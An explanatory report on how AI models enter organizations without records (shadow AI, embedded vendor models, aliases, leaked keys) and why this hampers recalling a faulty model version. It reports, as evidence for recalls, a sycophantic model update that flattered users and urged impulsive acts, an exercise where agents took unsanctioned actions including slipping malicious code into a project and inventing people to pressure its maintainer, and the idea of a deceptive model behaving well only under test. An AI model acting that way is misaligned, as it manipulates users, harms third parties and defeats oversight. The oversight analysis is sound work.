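# Undeclared AI Models Inside Organizations and the Ability to Recall a Bad One

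## What it means to recall a model

A model recall means finding every place where a particular AI model is in use and ending that use, usually because someone has found the model unsafe after its release. The word comes from physical goods, such as a car or a drug that a manufacturer recalls when a defect turns up after customers have it. Organizations now depend on AI models as a factory depends on bought parts. Staff ask chatbots questions, programmers write code that calls a model over the internet, and software companies build models into products that hospitals, banks and government agencies bought for other reasons.

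An undeclared dependency is a model that an organization relies on but has no record of. Some begin as shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without their employer's approval or knowledge. Others come with software whose maker didn't disclose the model inside it. When a model goes bad, the people who have to stop it can stop only the uses they can find.

### One request, from screen to server

Suppose a claims clerk at an insurance company clicks a "Summarize" button in the claims software. The insurer is the deploying organization, meaning the organization where the model is used. The firm that sells the software is the vendor. The model that writes the summary is an embedded model, meaning it runs inside the vendor's product, and the insurer may never learn its name.

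The click sends the text of the claim to the vendor's servers, where a program adds instructions, the name of the model to use, and an API key. An API is an interface through which one program calls another, and the key is a secret string that identifies the account to charge for each call. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires a key in every request and ties each key to one workspace in the customer's account.

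The vendor may send the request straight to the provider, the company that developed the model. Or the vendor may send it to a host, a cloud company that runs the provider's model on its own servers and sells access to it, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service. In that case, the request may never reach the provider. Either way, the summary comes back to the clerk's screen and is billed to the vendor's account, which may not include the insurer's name.

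The path is shorter when a colleague of the clerk writes a small script that calls the provider directly from a laptop, using a personal API key billed to a private credit card. The insurer then has no contract or invoice it could use to trace the model.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see | How it can stop the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The button and the summary | The model, unless the vendor names it | Stop using the feature |
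| Deploying organization | Its contract with the vendor and its own traffic to the vendor | The vendor's call to the model | Turn the feature off, if the vendor supplies a switch, or drop the product |
| Vendor | The text and the model name its program asks for | Which weights produce the answer, if the provider can repoint that name | Ask for another model, or withdraw the key |
| Host | The vendor's account and the model it calls | The vendor's own customers | Refuse the account, or disable the model on its servers |
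| Provider | Requests to its own servers | The text of requests that a host handles | Disable the model on its own servers |

On Bedrock, the host and the model provider divide this control. According to AWS's *Data retention* (AWS is Amazon's cloud business), customers can call Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 there only if they let AWS keep their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for possible human review, unless they have a special exemption. AWS rejects requests to these models from accounts with a stricter privacy setting. So the host can already refuse one named model to one named account, which is the kind of control a recall needs. Anthropic does not receive the prompts. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that model providers cannot enter the accounts in which Amazon runs their models. A provider that discovers a fault therefore depends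 on the host to check Bedrock traffic for harm and disable the copies of the model there.

One model can have many such outlets. Anthropic's *Release notes* list six for Claude Fable 5.2. Two of them are on Google's cloud, where Anthropic manages one and Google manages the other. A customer who knows only that it buys Claude "through Google" does not know which company would have to switch the model off.

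Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, may be the most widespread real counterpart of the clerk's button. In January 2026 Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf, and turned Anthropic's models on by default for most commercial customers outside the UK, the EU and the EFTA countries. With the setting on, Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint can use those models by default to write or revise content. In June Microsoft also made OpenAI a subprocessor, so some Copilot requests can run on OpenAI's servers instead of Microsoft's (Berry, 2026). An employee who pressed the same button all year may have reached models from two providers on different companies' servers. Administrators have a switch for Anthropic's models, but it controls them as a group, so it can't turn off only a bad one.

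### Names, aliases and versions

A recall must target a model version, which is one fixed set of weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model responds. Product names such as ChatGPT or Claude cover many versions. Programs use a more exact string, the model ID. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each Claude ID refers to a single snapshot whose weights do not change. An alias, by contrast, is a name that the provider can switch to a different version without the customer changing anything.

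An alias and a fixed snapshot's ID can look nearly identical. The string claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its IDs with the 4.6 generation. Cloud hosts also spell the IDs differently. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 has extra text at both ends on Amazon Bedrock, and on Google's cloud it has an @ sign instead of a hyphen before the date. A plain text search for Anthropic's ID would therefore find Amazon's spelling but miss Google's.

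Some aliases move every few weeks. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new snapshots behind the name chat-latest on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, so a program that called it from July through November used four snapshots with no change to its code. A model can also change under a name that does not look like an alias. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without changing the name.

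Customers also cannot infer from a change in a model's behavior that its version has changed. In September, OpenAI fixed an image-handling bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Anthropic warns that the software around a model, including its safety filters, can change and slightly alter the output while the weights stay the same.

A customer using a vendor's product may not even know the exact name of the model inside it. One user of the coding platform Replit had to ask on the company's forum whether the platform's built-in GPT-4o was a fixed snapshot or an alias that might stop working in April 2026 (*Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*).

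### Why a released model may need recalling

Testing sometimes catches a problem before release. In September 2026, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, so customers had nothing to recall (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). But tests before release will not catch everything, and *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for restricting models already in use, gives several reasons. The tools for risk assessment are young, and the range of uses is too broad to cover. Some failures appear only when a model meets other systems or determined attackers. A deceptive model might recognize a test and behave well until it is over. People also keep finding ways to make a released model more capable, such as giving it new tools, so the model in use can do more than the one the developer tested.

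The clearest example is from April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated evaluations and small-scale user trials had looked good, and that it had launched the update even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was close to the easiest possible recall, since OpenAI ran both the model and the product and had a good earlier version to return to. Even so, users had little chance of identifying the bad version themselves, because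 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year and had not announced this one in advance.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it cannot say how likely such conduct is elsewhere. The exercise is therefore much better evidence of what the weights can do than of what any customer's copy will do. It still raises the question of who else is running those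 weights, and with which safeguards. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security alert, which it could do because it had started them all itself.

Discovery can also come late. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving its agents, some of which involved financial, medical and government data, and rated two of them critical. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had not discovered or disclosed those two until months afterward. By then, a customer would have to trace which version it had been using months earlier, as well as the one it uses now.

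The provider does not always make this decision. In June 2026 the US government had Fable 5 taken offline. *Ship it then apologize* (Information Matters, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the grounds as "verbal evidence" of a vulnerability. The same year, the Pentagon began removing Claude from US military systems.

### Cars, drugs and models

In US drug and food regulation, a recall is a firm's removal or correction of a product that breaks the law. FDA's *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart C* (2022) counts repair, relabeling and destruction on the spot as correction, so a firm can recall a product without taking it back. *What is and isn't a product recall* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) shows that usage varies. After the 737 Max crashes, Boeing issued a "service bulletin" and the aviation regulator a "directive", while the consumer advocate Ralph Nader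 called for a recall. The terms are used loosely for AI too. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* argues that proposed "bans" on companion chatbots for children are in effect recalls, because they would take an unsafe product off the market.

A product recall depends on records. The FDA, the US regulator of food and drugs, tells firms to code each production lot so they can identify bad stock, and to list the businesses they shipped it to. Each of those businesses should keep its own list and pass the notice on. For cars, vehicle identification numbers and state registrations are used to identify the affected vehicles and find their owners. Even then, many owners never respond. *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, reports an average completion rate of 73.4 percent for 2024 vehicle recalls, the highest since at least 2014. That year's averages for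 child seats, tires and other equipment ranged from 12.3 to 57.3 percent. NHTSA attributes the gap mainly to registration, since states keep records of car owners but there is no comparable list for car seats.

A hosted model is in one way much easier to recall than a car, because the customer holds no copy. The provider or host can disable the version on its own servers, which is called a switch-off. Providers routinely do this to old models. Once OpenAI has shut down a model, for example, it no longer accepts requests through the standard API. Carmakers get part of the same benefit when they fix a defect with an over-the-air software update, which saves owners a trip to the dealer.

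In other respects, a model is as hard to recall as an unregistered car seat, or harder. The customer has no serial number, only a name in a line of code, and perhaps not even that if the model is embedded in a product. If the name is an alias, it can point to different weights next month, whereas a drug's lot code stays with the box. The host knows which vendor uses the model, and the vendor knows which insurer uses its product, but there may be no one with a full list of users. Switching a model off also stops it only on the servers of the company that does so. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Models fine-tuned from the bad one or trained on its outputs can also keep running after the original stops.

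### Four questions for judging a recall

A switch-off is therefore one step in a recall, and its success does not settle whether the recall worked. That depends on four questions.

1. Has someone found every use? An AI inventory, an organization's list of the AI it has, answers this only as far as the list goes. The script with the personal key and the "Summarize" button are both likely to be missing from it.

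2. Do they know which version each use involves? Too narrow an answer misses the same weights under a host's different spelling. Too broad an answer removes sound models that people need, much as a drug maker without lot codes would have to pull every box.

3. Has the use ended? A vendor whose access fails at one host may be able to call the same version through another. Old permissions can outlast new rules, too. Since September 2026 OpenAI has let administrators forbid the creation of new API keys, but the keys that already exist go on working.

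4. Can they show that it has ended? Drug and food regulation has a procedure for this, the effectiveness check, in which someone contacts the recipients of a product to confirm that they got the notice and acted on it. The US rule, as given in FindLaw's *Recall strategy*, sets five levels, from Level A, which means contacting every recipient, through 10 percent at Level C and 2 percent at Level D to no checks at all at Level E. Every level above the lowest assumes that the firm has a list of recipients to draw on. With an undeclared dependency the recipient is not on the list, and a recall could pass a Level A check in full while the model went on running.

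## How models come into use without a record, and how often

An organization usually records a model because of a purchase, a contract or a security review. Models can also arrive by at least eight other routes, and those that do can go unrecorded. Five of these routes start with staff, and three with a vendor or cloud service that the organization already uses. Each route leaves evidence, but often with someone who has no reason to pass it on.

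### Models that staff bring in

The simplest route is a personal chatbot account. The claims clerk opens ChatGPT in a browser, logs in with a private email address and pastes in a claim. The insurer can find a connection to ChatGPT in its logs if the clerk uses the office network, but it sees nothing if the clerk uses their own phone. OpenAI has a record of the account but little to connect it to the insurer, because the email address is private.

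When people sign up for a tool by clicking "Sign in with Google" or "Sign in with Microsoft" with a work identity, the employer's sign-in system records an OAuth grant, a standing permission for the tool to use that identity. Most sign-ups for online AI tools happen this way, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Shadow AI Risks Security Teams Can't Afford to Ignore*, an article by an executive at the security firm ReversingLabs. But a work address doesn't prove that the employer controls the account, because people also use work addresses to open free or personal plans.

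When a programmer buys an API key on a private card, the employer sees the charge only if the programmer claims it as an expense. The office network may show traffic to api.openai.com, the address programs use, rather than chatgpt.com, which people open in a browser. The provider has the best record, since it knows the account and receives a model ID with every request. But if three teams share a key, the provider can't tell from it which team sent a request, and withdrawing the key to stop one team's program stops all three.

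The request may also pass through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which resells hundreds of models from many providers through a single API. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of AI agents on company computers, points out that the traffic then goes to the aggregator whichever model is used. In most such software, a user can switch routes by changing a single setting.

Programmers sometimes paste a key into the program that uses it. Every copy of the code then contains the key, and the program can keep calling the model after its author changes jobs. The code is a trace of the model's use, and anyone at the organization who can read it can find the key. If the code is public, strangers can also find the key and charge their use to the organization's account. In July 2025 Krebs on Security reported that Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government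 Efficiency with access to sensitive Social Security databases, had leaked a key for the AI company xAI.

Staff also install agents, which are programs in which a model decides what to do next and does it with tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent on a work computer uses its user's credentials, so other systems may be unable to distinguish its actions from the employee's. Commercial agents such as Claude Code and Codex leave settings files in the user's folders, where an administrator could find them. A homemade agent can be a script of a few dozen lines, which doesn't appear in a list of installed software because it has no installer. The model's provider sees only the account that the agent uses.

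Agents can add to the problem by writing scripts, scheduling them and connecting new services, some of which call models themselves. Canale and Soulis built a simple mathematical model in which the number of hidden tools grows exponentially once these by-products multiply faster than the organization retires them. They say the model is not a measurement, and nobody knows whether by-products multiply that fast in real organizations.

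The last way staff bring in models is by downloading the weights, which is the hardest route for anyone outside to see. The website Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, and free programs such as Ollama run them on a local machine. Once downloaded, a model needs no internet connection. Whoever published the weights can't see who is running them, and the employer has at most a log of the download and a file on someone's disk.

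### Models that arrive through existing suppliers

A vendor can add a model to software that the organization approved long before. The insurer may have reviewed its claims software before the product had any AI, and then an update adds the "Summarize" button. Nobody at the insurer buys anything or creates a login, and the traffic still goes to the vendor's servers. The update may leave a line in the release notes, a new switch in the administrator's settings or an extra name on the vendor's list of subprocessors, but these help only if someone reads them. Microsoft made this kind of change when it turned on Anthropic's models in Copilot. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists AI features inside business platforms among the common channels of shadow AI, though an employee who uses one may be doing what the employer wants.

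The vendor's own suppliers can also bring in a model. Suppose the claims software sends scanned letters to another company to turn into text, and that company starts using a language model to do this. The insurer has no contract with this company and sees none of its traffic, and even the vendor may not know about the model. Merritt Baer, the security chief at Enkrypt AI, told VentureBeat that a typical company would have to map such second- and third-hand calls "from scratch under pressure".

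Staff can create a similar link by connecting an AI note-taker to the company's Salesforce account. This link is much easier to find, because Salesforce gives administrators a list of connected apps, and its audit log records who installed each one.

The remaining route is a cloud account that the organization already pays for. An engineer with the right permissions can start calling a model on Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure without bringing in a new supplier, and the cost goes on the existing bill. Of the eight routes, this one leaves the organization with the best record of its own. Its cloud administrators can look up the charges, but whoever keeps the AI inventory has to think to ask them.

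### The same problem in the 2010s

Organizations had an earlier version of this problem when staff began signing up for cloud services, such as online storage, without telling the IT department. Cisco, which makes network equipment, compared how many cloud services its large customers' IT departments thought were in use with how many appeared in their network records. In data from January 2014 to July 2015, Cisco found that the average company used more than 730, while IT departments estimated about 51. At the end of 2015, Cisco put the average at 1,220, about 13 times the IT departments' estimate of 91.

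Those numbers should be discounted somewhat, because Cisco gathered them through a service it sold for managing cloud use, and because a count of services gives one that a single person tried the same weight as one that a department depends on. Cisco's averages imply that IT departments didn't know of more than 90 percent of the services, but Andras Cser, an analyst at Forrester Research, put shadow IT at closer to 30 to 40 percent, as CIO Dive reported. There is stronger evidence that IT leaders underestimate shadow IT than there is for any exact figure. A systematic review of 107 studies, which Canale and Soulis cite, concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate its extent.

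Researchers also largely agree that this happens because staff need tools sooner than the IT department can supply them, and cloud services made it easy to get them elsewhere. Few of these people mean any harm. In figures Cisco quoted, 83 percent of IT staff admitted using unsanctioned software or services, and 80 percent of end users had software that IT had not cleared. Doug Ross of the consulting firm Capgemini gives much the same explanation for AI in Communications of the ACM's *The Real, Significant Threat of Shadow AI*, saying that new tools keep coming out while a company is still reviewing the last one.

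According to VentureBeat, most security teams eventually caught up with cloud services because each new application brought a new login and a new store of data. The methods that worked on shadow IT will probably find only part of shadow AI, because a personal chatbot account may leave that kind of trace but a model that a vendor calls from its own servers does not.

### What workers admit to

Several surveys have asked employees directly. Canale and Soulis cite the largest, a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, and an earlier one by Microsoft and LinkedIn. The security firm BlackFog (2026) commissioned a survey of employees at companies with more than 500 staff, half in the UK and half in the US. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports another, by Cybernews.

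| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | 31,000 people | 78 percent of those who use AI bring their own AI tools to work |
| Global study, 2025 | 48,000 people | 44 percent of employees have used AI in ways that break their employer's policy, and 61 percent have avoided revealing their use |
| BlackFog, November 2025 | 2,000 employees | 49 percent use AI tools at work that their employer has not sanctioned |
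| Cybernews, in Journal of Accountancy | More than 1,000 US employees | 59 percent use AI tools that their company has not formally approved |

The results are closer than they look. Microsoft and LinkedIn's 78 percent covers only people who use AI, and they made up 75 percent of the knowledge workers in the study, which implies that about 59 percent of knowledge workers brought their own tools. That figure matches the Cybernews result and is 10 points above BlackFog's, although employers may have approved some of those tools. The 44 percent measures something different, because a person can break policy by pasting customer data into an approved tool.

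A reasonable estimate is therefore that roughly half of employees at the surveyed companies use AI without approval. The estimate could be too low, because people who hide their use from an employer may also hide it in a survey. It could also be too high, because BlackFog sells protection against data theft and Microsoft sells an approved alternative, so both gain from a large number.

In BlackFog's survey, 51 percent of respondents had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval or oversight. According to BlackFog's release, 69 percent of respondents at president or C-level believed that speed trumps privacy or security, compared with 37 percent of those in administrative roles. VentureBeat's account is slightly different, reporting that 69 percent of top executives were "fine with" unapproved tools.

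### What security chiefs know

Employees can't see the models that arrive through vendors, but security chiefs could in principle report on them. The nearest thing to a measurement is a yearly survey of 200 US security chiefs by Panorays, which sells software for managing suppliers' security risks. Panorays (2026) reports that 15 percent have full visibility of third-party security risks, while Panorays (2025) reported that 3 percent had full visibility of their whole supply chains, including suppliers' suppliers. VentureBeat presented this as a rise in full visibility into software supply chains, but the rise may partly reflect a change of question. Neither figure is about AI models, and a security chief could have a good view of suppliers' risks without knowing which models they call. SC Media reported a more telling result from the 2026 survey, that only 41 percent monitor risk beyond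 their direct suppliers. The other 59 percent would be unlikely to notice a model that a vendor's supplier had added.

In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 20 percent of organizations said they had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI, and 11 percent were unsure. For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organizations, all of which had suffered a breach. The 20 percent is widely quoted as the share of data breaches that shadow AI accounts for, but it is the share of breached organizations that reported such an incident, and it can't be used to estimate how many organizations have shadow AI. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organizations with a lot of shadow AI than at those with little or none. Measured against the average for all breaches, the extra cost was about $200,000. The $670,000 is widely quoted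 as the amount shadow AI adds to the cost of a breach, but neither comparison shows that shadow AI caused the difference.

IBM's newer edition (2026) covers 602 breached organizations. The share with a shadow-AI incident rose to 43 percent, and those breaches cost $5.39 million on average, about $400,000 more than the average for all breaches. But ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the report, cautions that Ponemon picks a different set of organizations each year and does not pick them at random. IBM also sells the kind of products the findings favor. The jump is large enough that some real increase seems likely, but it does not show that the share doubled across the economy.

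The answers also depend on whether an organization has looked for unapproved AI. In the 2025 report, only 37 percent of organizations had an AI policy, and 34 percent of those, or about one in eight of the whole sample, ran regular audits for unapproved AI. Many of the 69 percent that reported no shadow-AI incident probably couldn't tell whether they'd had one.

### What network and browser records show

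Security firms that handle their customers' web traffic can count AI use without surveying anyone. One of them, Netskope, found a large shift toward approved accounts between October 2024 and October 2025. Among AI users at its customers, the share who used personal AI apps fell from 78 to 47 percent, while the share with accounts managed by their organization rose from 25 to 62 percent (9 percent were in both groups by the end). The shift stalled around March 2026. In Netskope's data to July 2026, 30 percent of AI users used only personal apps and another 14 percent used both kinds, so 44 percent still used personal apps, only 3 points below the October 2025 share.

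Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a browser-security company that Akamai had bought, and counts conversations instead of people. Of the conversations, 47 percent took place under personal identities. Among those under a work identity, 14.4 percent were on a personal plan. Only about 45 percent of all conversations therefore had both a work identity and a company license, the kind that an employer could hope to list. Personal identities accounted for more than 60 percent of conversations with ChatGPT but under 2 percent of those with Gemini Enterprise, a Google product for businesses.

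Netskope and Akamai roughly agree on personal use, but traffic counts can also differ widely. Netskope found that 59 percent of users at its median customer used AI apps every week, while LayerX put the share of people who write prompts weekly at under 20 percent. Netskope counted an average of 8 AI apps per organization in 2025. Prompt Security, a security firm quoted in Communications of the ACM, counted 67 AI tools, 90 percent of them without the IT department's approval. Each firm sees only its own customers and sets its own definition of an AI app, so their numbers are better for following a trend than for estimating a total.

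These firms can see more than personal accounts. By October 2025, 70 percent of Netskope's customers had traffic to OpenAI's API address, 33 percent used OpenAI's models through Azure and 27 percent used Amazon Bedrock. By July 2026, 41 percent were using Ollama to run downloaded models, and 75 percent were using Claude Code, which almost none had used a year earlier. Netskope doesn't say how much of this use was approved. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 environments, which found that about half of developers had installed at least one MCP server, a program that connects an agent to outside tools or data, on their own machines. The study also found that some of these servers were missing from the central inventory.

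### Keys left in public code

Code scans provide the most exact count, but only of leaked keys and other secrets. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, scans the code that people publish on GitHub, the main website for sharing software. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81 percent more than in 2024. GitGuardian's total for secrets of every kind rose by 34 percent over the same period, to 28.65 million. GitHub blocks many secrets before publication, but keys from newer AI companies are more likely to get past its filter.

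GitGuardian's figure of 1.3 million leaked keys is not a count of hidden uses of models. Secrets for supporting services, such as databases and tools for coordinating AI programs, were five times as likely to leak as those for core providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, SC Media reported. Many of the people who leaked keys may not have been at work, either. More than half of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 first published code there that year, according to GitGuardian, presumably including students and hobbyists. But the scan covers only public code, so the figure leaves out any keys in the code that companies keep private, which is most of their code.

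Leaks of OpenRouter keys grew 48-fold in a year, the fastest growth of any type. This matters for a recall because one OpenRouter key gives access to hundreds of models from different providers, so someone who finds a key still has to learn which of those models the program calls.

### The number nobody has

None of these sources measures how much of an organization's AI use could be traced to a particular model version, which anyone planning a recall would need to know. Surveys cover tools, traffic counts record apps and web addresses, and code scans identify the company that issued a key. A survey answer of "ChatGPT" or a log entry for api.openai.com could refer to any of dozens of versions. Netskope comes closest with a ranking of the models that organizations run in Ollama, where Google's Gemma 4 is first, followed by various versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. But the ranking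 covers only one way that models come into use, and a name such as Gemma 4 can refer to several sets of weights.

The counts omit models inside vendors' products. Netskope and Akamai can record that the clerk opened the claims software, but not the vendor's call to the model. The clerk probably wouldn't report using the model in a survey either, since the employer approved the software. The percentages above therefore cover only models that staff bring in themselves, and there is no comparable estimate for models that come through vendors.

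### Do bans or approved tools reduce hidden use?

Some employers respond by banning generative AI tools, as Samsung did in 2023 after staff uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Direct evidence on what happens after a ban is thin. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked at companies that did not allow generative AI. Some of the eight said they used it secretly and avoided leaving AI-generated material that could get them into trouble, which would make their use harder to find than if there had been no ban. The group is small and has an unusually strong reason to want the tools, because AI can make up for software they find hard to use. In a mathematical model of staff-supplied AI cited by Canale and Soulis, a ban also left about as much risk as the baseline measures,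 but that result depends on the model's assumptions.

The best evidence for blocking comes from Netskope. In its data to October 2025, 90 percent of organizations blocked at least some AI apps. The number of AI apps that Netskope tracked grew fivefold in a year, but the number used by the average organization rose only from 6 to 8. In the top 1 percent of organizations, where controls were looser, it rose from 47 to 89. Netskope sells blocking tools, and organizations that block more may differ in other ways. Netskope also can't see employees who leave the office network and use their phones instead, as Ross says developers do. Blocking seems to keep down the number of different apps on company networks, but these figures don't show whether it reduces the number of people using AI where their employer can't see it.

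There is better evidence for approved tools, again from Netskope. As managed accounts spread, the share of AI users on personal apps fell from 78 to 47 percent in a year. But the number of AI users at the average organization tripled in that same year. A company that began with 100 AI users, 78 of them on personal apps, would have 300 a year later, with 141 on personal apps, an increase of about 80 percent. The rise might well have been larger without the approved tools, but no study compares similar organizations with and without them.

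Approval also doesn't stop people from using other accounts. In BlackFog's survey, 63 percent thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option, which suggests that offering one would help. But 34 percent admitted to using free versions of tools their company had approved, which means they used an approved product through an unapproved account. In Netskope's data, the share of AI users with both kinds of account grew from 4 percent in late 2024 to 14 percent by mid-2026.

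Regardless of these percentages, an approved tool helps with a recall because it gives the organization an account, an administrator and a supplier to call, none of which a ban provides. But neither policy affects the models that vendors bring in. Whether the insurer forbids chatbots or buys every clerk a good one, the "Summarize" button will still use whatever model the vendor has chosen.

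## What the law makes organizations record, and who can order a recall

Some laws require organizations to list the AI they use or the technology suppliers they depend on. A few of these lists cover AI inside a vendor's product, which surveys and traffic counts miss. But regulators designed the lists for other purposes, such as informing the public or supervising suppliers, and the main ones in the US and the EU have no field for an exact model version. A fair test of each list is whether someone could use the completed record to find where the organization runs a particular model version, which is the first step in a recall.

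### The US federal inventory

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year and publish most of the list. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued the rules in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives the detailed instructions.

Each entry describes a use case, a specific job that AI does for the agency. A use counts even if the AI is embedded in another system or a third party built or bought it for the agency. An agency that is unsure whether to report a use should report it. So if a federal agency had the clerk's claims software, it would have to account for the "Summarize" button.

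An agency would not have to name the model on the form, which has up to 32 fields for one use case. Nine of those fields apply only to high-impact uses that are fully deployed. The form has a field for the vendor's name and another for the name of the system, if the agency has given it a security authorization, but none for the model or its version. The closest is a free-text box about the data used to train or test the model, and an agency that bought the software may know little about that data.

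OMB judged it "impracticable" to require a separate inventory entry for every instance of off-the-shelf commercial AI, so agencies can report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarizing long reports and writing code. An agency where thousands of people draft documents with AI can report that once, unless the use is high-impact. People do these jobs with general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, so the inventory has the least detail where a bad general-purpose model would probably have the most users.

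The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to file the inventory that covers most of the federal government. The Pentagon was therefore exempt when it set out to remove Claude from its systems in 2026.

A yearly list also goes out of date. FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, reports that the government first set deadlines of November 4 and December 2 for the 2025 inventory, and that the first fell during a government shutdown. The final instructions gave agencies until December 22 to report and until January 28, 2026 to publish. Agencies may update their public lists during the year, but the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), for example, was last updated on February 6. OpenAI has changed the model behind its chat-latest alias at least three times since then. Agencies also report a retired use only once and can then drop it, so someone who learns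 of a fault late may find no entry for a use that ended two years earlier.

The inventory could still help start a recall. Each entry in an agency's own copy has an email address, so an official could find every use case that lists the bad model's developer as the vendor and email the people responsible. This would miss models that the agency reaches through Microsoft, Amazon or a claims-software company, because the vendor field would contain that company's name instead of the developer's.

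### What auditors found missing

Agencies have not always filled in even the required fields. A December 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies. Some entries lacked the AI's life-cycle stage, for example, and two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. GAO recommended that 15 agencies add required information and bring their data into line with the guidance. In all, it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about the inventories and other federal AI requirements.

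GAO analyzed the use cases that agencies had reported rather than searching for unreported ones. It also measured the inventories against the federal rules, and agencies don't have to name a model on OMB's current form. An agency could therefore correct every fault of the kind GAO found and still be unable to trace a model version. To test whether an inventory would work in a recall, an auditor would have to find models through invoices or network records and check whether they are on the list.

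ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reports 3,611 AI use cases at 56 agencies for 2025, up from roughly 2,133 at 41 agencies the year before. Part of this increase of about 69 percent comes from wider reporting.

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in policing or to judge whether people qualify for credit. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament had approved (European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026)). The amendment affects record-keeping mainly by delaying these duties. They now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and medical devices.

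The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. In the Act, "provider" can mean the developer of a model or the company that sells a system under its own name, so the maker of the claims software would be a provider too. Before selling most kinds of high-risk system, that company must register the system in an EU database, most of which is public. A public authority that uses the system must also register and link its use to the system's entry, but a private company doesn't have to.

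An entry in the database includes the system's trade name, any other reference needed to trace it, its purpose, the countries where it is available and its status, which can be "recalled". The company that sells the system must keep the entry up to date. A public hospital could therefore learn from the database that a product it uses has been recalled. But an entry does not have to name the model inside the product, so a search for a bad model might return nothing even if dozens of registered products used it.

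Regulators can get more information from the technical documentation that the seller must keep for them for 10 years. It covers the system's version and any ready-made components from third parties. A regulator could use these files to trace a model one product at a time, but only if it already knew which products to ask about.

The database would not help the insurer in the running example, because the insurer is a private company. The "Summarize" button is also probably not high-risk, since the Act's entry on insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

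The Act also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, if the organizations control those logs. This could matter when a fault takes months to emerge, as the two critical OpenAI incidents did. When a model runs inside a vendor's product, though, the vendor is more likely to control the logs, and it has the same six-month minimum.

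### What a model's developer must pass on

Since August 2025 the AI Act has also covered general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The developer of such a model must give documentation to any company that intends to build the model into its own products. The documentation must include the model's release date, size, license, intended tasks and methods of distribution, and the versions of related software. It does not have to include the model's own version, although the release date would often narrow that down. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, and most models with freely available weights are exempt unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk.

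The developer gives this documentation to the vendor, but the provisions don't require the vendor to pass it on to the insurer. They also don't require the developer to keep a list of the vendors that use its model, which is the list most needed in a recall. A drug maker, by comparison, should know which businesses it shipped each lot to.

The vendor of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the supplier of its model about the information and technical help the vendor will receive. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. A clause requiring the supplier to report a faulty version and the vendor to warn its customers would be easy to add, but the amended Act leaves that decision to the parties.

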